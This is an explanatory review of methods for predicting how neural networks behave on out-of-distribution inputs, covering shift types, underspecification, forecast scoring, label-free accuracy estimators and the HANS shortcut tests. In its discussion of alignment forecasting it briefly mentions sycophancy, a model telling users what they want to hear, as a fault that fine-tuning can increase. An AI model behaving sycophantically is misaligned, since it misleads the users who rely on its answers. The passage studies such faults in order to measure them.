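# Predicting how neural networks behave on inputs unlike their training data, and building tests from the predictions

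## What it means to predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. During training, a program feeds example inputs to the network, compares each output with the desired one and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers then measure accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of examples collected in the same way but kept out of training. A high score is good evidence that the network will do about as well on more data from the same source. It is much weaker evidence of how the network will do on other data. Networks in use constantly receive such data, including pictures from a new camera, records of patients from another country and sentences longer than any in the training set.

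Researchers have developed several ways to forecast what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs. A forecast here is a claim about how a model will behave on given inputs, made before anyone runs the model on them. The evidence for it may come from the model's outputs on other inputs, its training data, its architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) or its internal computations. The study of those computations is called interpretability.

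### Kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and was collected in the same way. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its source differs in a stated way. Without a stated difference, "unlike the training data" is too vague to test. For example, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether an item's price lay between two bounds. They made an OOD version by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which left the arithmetic unchanged.

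The usual classification starts from the joint probability of inputs x and correct labels y, which factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, so the inputs look different but the correct label for each stays the same. The lira sign is an example. In concept shift, the link between input and label changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, illustrates this with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The review calls a change in both factors full shift. It also uses "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), whereas *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) uses that term only for a change in p(y), as when a disease becomes more common.

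Under concept shift, one could forecast a classifier's output exactly and still not know whether it is correct, because correctness depends on labels that have changed. The classifier computes its output from the input alone, so it treats "it doesn't run" the same way in both reviews unless something else in the text marks the difference.

Two kinds of shift matter for neural networks, although the formula does not treat them separately. Test inputs may be longer than the training inputs, as when researchers reserve the longest sentences of a translation corpus for the test. They may also combine familiar parts in new ways, as when a network that has learned "walk", "jump" and "walk twice" is tested on "jump twice". Both are normally covariate shifts, since the task is unchanged, but the test inputs fall in regions where the training data contain no examples.

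According to *TableShift*, nearly every real-world shift is an unknown mixture of changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x). Shifts are also hard to identify in large language models because outsiders often cannot see the training data. Hupkes and colleagues use the label "assumed shift" for studies that assume the training and test data differ without checking.

### Why the training data leave the rule open

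Training minimises error on in-distribution data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the training objective therefore leaves out-of-distribution performance undetermined by definition. Many different rules can produce the same answers on the training data but different answers elsewhere. A generalisation rule is one that fits the training data and also determines what the model does on other inputs.

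*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses machine translation as an example. The English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires a choice, and a system translates "The doctor" as the masculine "El doctor". Suppose that in the system's training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. Two simple rules then fit the data equally well.

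| Person in the sentence | In the training data? | Rule: masculine if a doctor | Rule: masculine if a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Yes | Masculine | Masculine |
| Woman in another job | Yes | Feminine | Feminine |
| Female doctor | No | Masculine | Feminine |
| Man in another job | No | Feminine | Masculine |

A sentence such as "The doctor said that she was late" separates the profession rule, which gives "el doctor", from the gender rule, which gives "la doctora". More data like the training set would never separate them. An input on which candidate rules give different answers is called a discriminating input.

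One such input may not be enough. The training data contains no female doctors or male nurses, and each could receive either the masculine or the feminine form, so four rules fit the data. The other two are "masculine only for men who are doctors" and "masculine for anyone who is a man or a doctor". If the system calls the female doctor "el doctor", that rules out the gender rule, but the profession rule and the "man or doctor" rule both still fit. Distinguishing between them requires a test with a male nurse.

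The same ambiguity arises in models far simpler than neural networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.25 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 days and when β = 0.35 and D = 10 days. The two infection curves coincide at first but later separate, peaking at about 15% of the population in the first case and 36% in the second.

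Large networks show the effect too. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that controls chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. On the standard test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was 0.3 points when the brightness changed, so how far training determines accuracy depends on the kind of shift. Copies of a larger classifier with far more pre-training varied less on pixelated images, but their accuracy still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast.

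In an experiment close to the doctor example, the same group trained copies of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. All the copies matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their gender-profession associations and American employment statistics was 0.3 for some copies and 0.7 for others.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, two networks trained with the same recipe may fail in different places. Reading the dataset can reveal which failures are possible, but one must examine a given network to learn which of them it has. In the more familiar problem, the training data favour a shortcut, meaning a rule that works because of an accidental regularity and fails when the regularity is absent. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had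 drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks helped predict the diagnosis, training any network for accuracy on those images would favour their use, and a careful reader of the dataset could have predicted the failure for all such networks.

### What one can forecast

The simplest thing to predict is a network's accuracy on a dataset, such as the share of pixelated images that a classifier will label correctly. A more detailed prediction is whether the network will be correct on a single input. Huang and colleagues, for example, forecast the probability that a language model will answer each question correctly. A third kind of prediction is which rule the network will follow. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on tasks that several rules solve perfectly, then forecast which rule each network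 would follow on unfamiliar inputs.

The remaining target is a tendency, meaning how often a model behaves in a certain way rather than whether its answers are right. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether fine-tuning on a given dataset will make a model more prone to faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. To measure each fault, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad option, sampled 20 answers to every question and counted how often the model picked the bad option. They describe this as a proxy for behaviour in open conversation, which it may not match.

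Forecasts of these targets differ in how much they specify. If a system translates 100 sentences, 20 of them about female doctors, a forecast of 80% accuracy is correct whether the system gets exactly those 20 wrong or makes 20 unrelated mistakes. A forecast that the system follows the profession rule specifies in advance which 20 sentences it will get wrong and the wrong word in each. This forecast is also easier to refute, because a few clear exceptions are enough, whereas a claim that an answer has a 70% chance of being right can only be refuted over many cases. Checking the rule forecast requires only the system's outputs, not correct translations.

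### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster assigns five inputs failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model then fails on the inputs that got 0.9 and 0.4.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random failure received a higher predicted probability of failure than a random success. Two failures and three successes make six pairs of one failure and one success. The forecaster ranks five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, giving the failure 0.4 and the success 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

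The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Here it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01)/5 = 0.166, and lower is better. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving all five probabilities would leave it unchanged, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.21.

Forecast scores need to be compared with a baseline. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, the fault increased in about 22% of cases, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right 78% of the time without distinguishing between cases. Their best method reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. A constant forecast of 0.22 would have a Brier score of about 0.17, so the method improves on it by roughly a fifth. The improvement looks larger, at nearly half, against a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores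 0.25.

AUROC scores, too, should usually be compared with a stronger baseline than random guessing. If some faults are common in every model, a forecaster that has only learned which faults are common will rank cases fairly well, and Chen and colleagues include such a forecaster among their baselines. Huang and colleagues compare their method with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which is very easy to obtain. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report the criticism that interpretability research has often left out comparisons with methods that don't use the network's internals.

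Rank correlation can score a forecast that is an ordering, such as a ranking of several models from most to least robust. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's forecast rank and its actual rank and n is the number of items. If a forecaster ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. A complete reversal gives −1. High scores are easy to get by chance on short lists. Four of the 24 possible orderings of four models score 0.8 or better, so a random guess does so one time in six. The natural baseline is to rank the models by ordinary test accuracy. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between that ranking and accuracy on photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.47.

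### From forecast to test

Sharkey and colleagues argue that no finite set of behavioural tests can fully capture how a model behaves, since some behaviour may appear only in circumstances nobody foresaw. A forecast helps researchers choose which inputs to test. They observe the model, forecast its behaviour, build and run inputs that could refute the forecast, then revise it and repeat.

In the translation case, an investigator might notice that one neuron (a single unit of the network) is active whenever the system writes "el doctor". She hypothesizes that the system follows the profession rule, and writes down her prediction that it will use the masculine for female doctors and the feminine for male nurses. She then writes sentences of both kinds and pairs each with a matched control that differs only in the property that should cause the failure, such as the same sentence with "he" instead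 of "she". When she runs the sentences, if the system also gets the controls wrong, gender is not the cause. If it uses the masculine for male nurses, the profession rule is wrong and the next hypothesis is "man or doctor". She needs new sentences to test that hypothesis, because the old ones suggested it.

The order of these steps matters because an explanation fitted to known results will almost always match them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability's situation with the replication crisis in psychology, where many published findings proved to be false positives. Psychologists responded in part with pre-registration, which means recording hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

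### Standards for claims about a network's internals

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability in general should meet this standard. They want its claims to be falsifiable, so that a specific test could prove them wrong; reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up across repeated runs and small disturbances; and predictive. They use "prediction" in the scientific sense of a testable expectation of what will happen under stated conditions, rather than the usual machine learning sense of the label or word that a model outputs.

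Their translation example shows why they also ask for the last of these. A neuron that determines the masculine article may respond to doctors or to men. If all the doctors in the data are men, both readings can be perfectly reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on other data can settle which is right. A developer who wants to remove a bias would alter the neuron under only one of the readings.

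They then grade four families of methods. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that represent a model's internal activity using a few features from a large dictionary. Concept bottlenecks make a model base its decision on concepts that human experts have named. Attention analysis examines how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a property from the model's internal activity.

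| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four now meets all three standards. Some of the grades are based on concrete evidence. For instance, Lee and colleagues cite a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers found in chat data and which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. But their position paper reports no experiments of its own and gives no scoring procedure, so the table records informed judgement, not measurement. Attention is marked as failing all three standards, which seems too harsh on at least one, because Li and colleagues successfully used attention patterns to forecast the rules their small networks followed.

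## Estimating accuracy on a new dataset without labels

A hospital that wants to use an existing classifier can easily collect scans from its own patients, but labelling them costs far more because an expert has to diagnose each one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict a model's accuracy on new data using the model, a validation set of held-out, labelled examples from the training distribution, and the new inputs without labels. Most of these methods use only the model's outputs, so people who cannot inspect its internals can also use them.

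### Counting confident answers

A classifier's average confidence on new inputs would predict its accuracy on them very well if its confidence matched its accuracy on every dataset. Developers can adjust a network until the two match on in-distribution data, but they rarely match on other datasets.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which counts examples above a confidence threshold instead of averaging confidence. ATC sets the threshold so that the share of validation examples below it equals the model's validation error. The predicted accuracy on the new dataset is the share of its examples above that threshold.

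Suppose a model answers eight of ten validation examples correctly, so its error is 20%. Two of the ten confidences must then fall below the threshold. With the confidences in the table, any threshold between 0.58 and 0.66 works, such as 0.60.

| Data | Confidence on each example | Above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45 | 8 of 10 |
| New | 0.98, 0.93, 0.90, 0.79, 0.71, 0.63, 0.57, 0.52, 0.44, 0.38 | 6 of 10 |

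The predicted accuracy on the new data is 60%, whereas average confidence would have given 68.5%. The two validation examples below the threshold need not be the two the model got wrong, because only the totals have to match.

Garg and colleagues compared forecasts with true accuracies on many image and text datasets. The version that usually did best replaced confidence with negative entropy, Σ p log p, which uses the model's probability for every label. On newly collected test photographs for ImageNet, a standard 1,000-category collection, its forecasts were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On artificially corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the errors were 3.9 and 11.9 points, respectively.

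The forecasts were much worse when the new data contained subtypes of a class that were missing from the training data, as when a network learns the class "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. ATC's average error on four datasets of this kind ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, and the competing methods did worse.

The same paper proves that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple case. A linear classifier uses two features, one that always separates the classes and a shortcut that usually does. Its errors and its answers below the threshold all come from examples where the shortcut indicates the wrong class. If such examples become twice as common, both totals double, so the estimate stays correct. The proof assumes that the reliable feature keeps the same range of values, and ATC can overestimate accuracy if that range shrinks.

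### Using other models as a guide

A developer with many models for the same task can look for a pattern in their accuracies. Miller, Taori and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and plotted each one's accuracy on in-distribution data against its accuracy on OOD data. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line, and OOD accuracy was usually well below in-distribution accuracy.

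The line is straightest on the probit scale. The probit function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches out the differences near 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b,

where a is the slope and b the intercept. For CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that researchers built by imitating the original CIFAR-10 procedure, the line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models (an R² of 0.995). It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

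Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation using a simplified problem. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)). The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so this movement hardly affects accuracy. Therefore Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy), the same line for every classifier.

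The derivation also assumes that the noise in the new data has the same covariance (the pattern of correlations between pixels) as the original data, up to a constant factor, which suggests that the line should fail when the covariances differ. Ordinary Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images violates this assumption, and R² was only 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

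Other failures have no such simple explanation. On slides of breast tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models with ImageNet pre-training followed a different line from models without it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can even make the slope negative, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on OOD data.

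A line that fits well is also of little use for comparing models with nearly equal accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that have almost the same position on the horizontal axis, so we cannot use the line to predict how they differ on pixelated images.

Fitting the line requires labels from the new dataset, which the developer lacks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between models can be used instead. The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so measuring it requires no labels. Across more than 20 benchmarks, whenever the accuracies of neural networks lay on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies did not lie on a line, the agreements didn't either.

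A developer can therefore fit the line to agreements and use it to forecast accuracy on the new dataset from validation accuracy. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. A network with 95% validation accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, and 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy. The accuracy line, which is fitted with labels, gives 87.9%. Agreement is a poorer substitute for accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a second imitation of the test set, where the same calculation gives about 88% from the agreement line and 84% from the accuracy line.

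A refined version also uses the new-data agreements of the particular model in question. Write A for a model's probit accuracy and G for a pair's probit agreement, with a prime for the new data. For models i and j,

(A′ᵢ + A′ⱼ)/2 = G′ᵢⱼ + a[(Aᵢ + Aⱼ)/2 − Gᵢⱼ].

Everything on the right-hand side can be measured without new labels. Three models give three equations for three unknown accuracies, and with more models, least squares gives the best fit.

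On eight datasets where the line held, the refined version had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 points. On two where it did not, the errors were about 5 points, less than half of ATC's, although plain average confidence did slightly better on one of them. Baek and colleagues stress that one can check whether the agreements form a line before trusting the forecast. The method doesn't require a large collection of models. Saved copies from successive stages of a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on new ImageNet photographs.

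Nobody has a full explanation of why agreement tracks accuracy, and in some cases it might not. If several translation systems have all learned the profession rule, they will agree on "el doctor" for every female doctor, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that they are performing well.

### Altering the inputs or retraining the model

Another clue to a model's accuracy is how stable its answers are under small changes that should not matter. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (Ng, Hulkund and colleagues, 2022) measures this by making several altered copies of each new input, such as a slightly rotated image or a review with a few words replaced, and recording the model's label for each copy. An input's neighbourhood invariance is the share of copies that receive the most common label. If a model labels seven of ten copies of a review "positive", two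 "neutral" and one "negative", the value is 0.7. The dataset's score is the average over all its inputs.

The researchers computed this score for 4,644 models on over 100 pairs of training and test sources, covering images, product reviews and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The score correlated with OOD accuracy at least as well as the rival measures in almost every setting. They reason that a model which ignores irrelevant changes effectively has a simpler problem to solve, and so should generalise better.

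The alterations must not change the correct label. Flipping a handwritten digit horizontally often produces a shape that isn't a digit, and a model's answers to it can't be used to judge the model's quality. The score also doesn't depend on which label the model gives most often, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to all ten copies scores a perfect 1.

Without true labels, the score can be used to rank models but not to estimate how accurate any of them is. In an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) converted scores to percentages by fitting a straight line from score to accuracy, using other models' results on the same new dataset. That fit requires true labels. Lee and colleagues cite neighbourhood invariance as a way to predict OOD behaviour from a model's internals, but it is calculated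 using only the labels that the model outputs.

Projection Norm does look inside the model, at its parameters. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, compute it in three steps:

1. Run the model on the new inputs and treat its answers as if they were correct labels.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pre-trained network from which the model started, and fine-tune it on the new inputs with those labels.
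3. Fine-tune another fresh copy on an equal number of real training examples, and measure the distance between the two sets of parameters. A larger distance forecasts a higher error.

The second network learns only from the model's answers on the new inputs. If those inputs have little in common with the training data, the answers contain little of what the model learned, and the two networks end up far apart. A method that uses only the model's outputs can miss such a difference between the datasets. For example, a linear model gives no weight to a feature that never varied in its training data, so its outputs stay the same when the feature starts to vary, even if the correct answers now depend on it.

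On corrupted images in 100 classes, Projection Norm explained 97.2% of the variation in error across datasets, compared with 93.9% for ATC. Both did far worse on the sentence task, at 60% and 52%. Projection Norm also needs a lot of new data. In the 100-class experiment, the variation it explained fell from 94% with 1,000 examples to 47% with 100. Its mistakes had almost no correlation with those of the output-based methods. The output-based methods' mistakes were strongly correlated with one another, so agreement among their forecasts is weak confirmation. All the methods failed to some degree on images that an attacker had altered to fool the model. For the strongest attack, the true error was 100%, but Projection Norm forecast 28% and the others forecast no error.

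### Why no method works for every shift

None of these methods can be made reliable for all shifts. Suppose none of the new inputs occurs in the training data. Their correct labels could then match all of the model's answers or none of them, and both possibilities are consistent with the training data and the unlabelled inputs. The model's accuracy would be 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, but any method without access to the labels must give the same forecast in both.

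The problem persists in less extreme cases. Suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness whenever a scan contains a shadow. In the training data, half the patients are ill, and the shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier is therefore right 80% of the time, and 60% of scans contain a shadow. At a new hospital, 75% of scans contain a shadow, and there are at least two possible explanations for the increase.

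| What changed at the new hospital | What stayed the same | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The illness is more common (75% of patients) | How often ill and healthy patients have a shadow | 85% |
| Shadows are more common | How likely a patient with or without a shadow is to be ill | 78% |

Accuracy rises at one hospital and falls at the other, but the unlabelled scans are identical, so a method that is right about one hospital must be wrong about the other. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy on new data only if the assumptions about the shift determine the correct labels for that data. Estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

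Covariate shift is one workable assumption if every kind of new input also occurs in the training data. One can then estimate accuracy by giving more weight to the kinds of validation examples that are more common in the new data than in the validation set. Sentences longer than any in the training data and new combinations of familiar parts don't meet this condition, so an accuracy estimate for them depends on a guess about how the model and the task extend beyond that data.

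### Comparing the methods on real shifts

Theory cannot guarantee any of the methods, so their value depends on which shifts occur in practice. Yu, Li and colleagues compared ten of the methods on 29 out-of-distribution datasets in *ODP-Bench*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. They used 1,444 trained models and left out methods that require further training, such as Projection Norm. For each dataset, they ranked the models by each method's forecast and by true accuracy, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.

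Four of the datasets consist of images with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. The other 25 include drawings of familiar objects, photographs from new cameras and product reviews. The table gives the average published correlations for the four methods that did best overall and for difference of confidences, which subtracts the drop in average confidence from the validation accuracy. One of the four, COTT, compares the model's predicted labels on the new data with the true label frequencies in the validation set.

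| Method | Four corruption datasets | Other 25 datasets | Worst single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| COTT | 0.91 | 0.54 | −0.88 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.91 | 0.63 | −0.64 |
| ATC | 0.86 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.75 | 0.47 (23 datasets) | −0.79 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.69 | 0.19 | −0.75 |

All five methods did better on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had used most often to show that such methods work. On the other datasets, ATC had the best average and its worst score was the least bad, but its lead over agreement was small. Scores also varied widely between datasets. ATC, agreement and COTT all scored above 0.98 on new ImageNet photographs, but agreement scored −0.64 on the breast-tissue slides, so choosing the model with the highest predicted accuracy there would tend to select a poor one.

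The three hardest datasets had a strong shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, and the test used blond men. Networks tend to confidently classify these men as not blond, so a method that relies on confidence counts many of the errors as successes. No method reached a correlation of 0.7 on this dataset. ATC scored 0.39, which shows that its guarantee for the two-feature classifier barely extends to real networks. COTT scored −0.83, perhaps because a test set with only one group has very different label frequencies from the validation set.

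Yu, Li and colleagues tested whether the narrowness of the test groups was itself the problem. They split PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, into its seven object categories and repeated the comparison within each. Five methods averaged correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, so narrowness alone did not cause the failure. The shortcut is a more likely cause, and shortcuts are often what a developer most wants to find.

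*ODP-Bench* ranks different models on one dataset, whereas the Projection Norm experiments ranked different datasets for one model. Ranking datasets is often easier, because accuracy differs greatly between mild and severe corruption. Correlations above 0.95 in earlier papers also often came from models that shared one architecture, while *ODP-Bench* mixes architectures. A high correlation in either kind of ranking doesn't show that the predicted accuracies are correct.

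### Success on one test set and another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's accuracy on one labelled OOD dataset is a guide to its accuracy on others, using the OPT and OLMo2 families of language models. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples of the sentence task from one dataset and measured its accuracy on seven others at successive stages of training.

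Accuracy on two OOD sets may rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on each OOD set from in-distribution accuracy at the same stage. They then correlated the residuals (actual minus predicted accuracy) for each pair of OOD sets. A positive correlation means that when the model does better than expected on one set, it tends to do better than expected on the other.

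The correlations showed no consistent pattern. Some pairs of datasets had strong positive correlations and others had negative ones, and the same pair could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Larger models did not show stronger correlations. Which model generalised better also depended on the test set. After fine-tuning on SNLI, one of the sentence datasets, the largest OPT model scored 77% on SciTail, which uses science questions, but 50% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. The largest OLMo2 model scored 61% on SciTail and 70% on PAWS.

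The evidence comes from a single task, small fine-tuning sets and models of at most 32 billion parameters, some of which may have been pre-trained on the test sets. It is consistent with accuracy-on-the-line, which describes the common trend that Boglioni and colleagues deliberately removed. But when a model does better on one OOD set than its in-distribution accuracy would predict, that is little reason to expect the same on another.

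Forecasting methods that learn from labelled OOD data have a similar weakness. Garg and colleagues tuned the difference-of-confidences method on shifts that kept the original subclasses of animals, then applied it to new subclasses. Tuning reduced the average error of its accuracy estimates from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's average error was 10.2 points without any OOD labels.

### Choosing which data to label

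For someone building a test, these forecasts are most useful for deciding which datasets to label. Suppose a team has unlabelled scans from twelve hospitals and can afford to label those from three. It can forecast the model's accuracy on each hospital's scans and start with the lowest. This requires a method that ranks datasets correctly for a single model. Yu, Yang and colleagues found that Projection Norm's rank correlation was about 0.99 on corrupted images, but only 0.66 and 0.79 for the two language models on the sentence task.

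A high forecast is a weaker reason to leave a dataset unlabelled, since confident errors from a shortcut also produce high forecasts. Labelling a small random sample from each hospital guards against this. If the true accuracy is 80%, labelling 100 random examples gives an estimate that is typically off by about 3 points, whatever the shift. ATC's 3.9-point error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is about what you would expect from labelling 70 examples at that accuracy, and its 18-point error on the hardest set of unfamiliar subclasses is about what you would expect from labelling only a handful. Disagreement between models can also help identify individual inputs to label, and a model's confidence gives some indication of which answers are wrong.

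None of these methods identifies the cause of the failures it predicts. If ATC estimates that a translation system is 60% accurate on a collection of hospital letters, the errors might come from unfamiliar medical vocabulary, long sentences or the profession rule. Testing each possible cause would require different test sentences and matched controls.

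## Predicting failures from the training data and the training objective

Researchers can sometimes predict the cause of a failure without labels from the new dataset or looking inside the model. They can, for example, search the training data for a shortcut that would score well there, then write inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The training data of large language models are usually too large or too secret to search this way, so researchers have instead used the training objective to predict which kinds of question should be hard for the model.

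### Three shortcuts in a language dataset

The classic example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, and "contradiction" or "neutral" otherwise. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could label this pair correctly by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

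McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposed three shortcuts of this kind, which they call heuristics. A model that follows one of them answers "entailment" whenever its condition holds:

- **Lexical overlap:** all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

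They then counted how many pairs in MNLI, a large crowdsourced training set for the task, each heuristic labels correctly and how many incorrectly. For each heuristic, the last column of the table shows a pair they wrote to expose it, in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

| Heuristic | Right in MNLI | Wrong in MNLI | Test pair (premise → hypothesis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
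| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

A model that used lexical overlap wherever it applied would be right on 89% of those pairs. The 261 exceptions do little to stop a model from learning this shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle these by learning a second shortcut that labels all such pairs "contradiction".

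The test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains sentences generated from templates. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which yields "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the wrong label and five on which it gives the right one. There are 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all.

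The second group of templates is a control. If a model failed simply because the sentences are artificial, it should do badly on both groups. To rule out some other explanations, McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs, so a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd, like "The book read the student". When an example depended on the constructions a verb allows, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

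Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which was then among the best, all scored well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the heuristics gave the correct answer. When the heuristics failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although random guessing would give 50%.

The forecast was wrong for some templates. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 49% on clauses that follow "if" or a similar word. The rule BERT had learned was therefore more complicated than any of the three heuristics.

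The failures could have come from the dataset, the architecture, or both. Architecture made some difference, since SPINN, one of the four models, receives a grammatical parse of each sentence and did best on the subsequence pairs. But other research had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, and adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. These results suggest that BERT could have learned a better rule and that MNLI provided too little training signal for it to do so.

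Researchers have to think of a shortcut before they can count how often it occurs. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have often discovered shortcuts in this task by chance or intuition. Researchers had earlier found that models could often label a pair correctly after seeing only one of its two sentences. HANS tests for three suspected shortcuts in MNLI, so a model that passed it might still rely on another that nobody had considered. The four models date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current language models.

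### One dataset, a hundred different models

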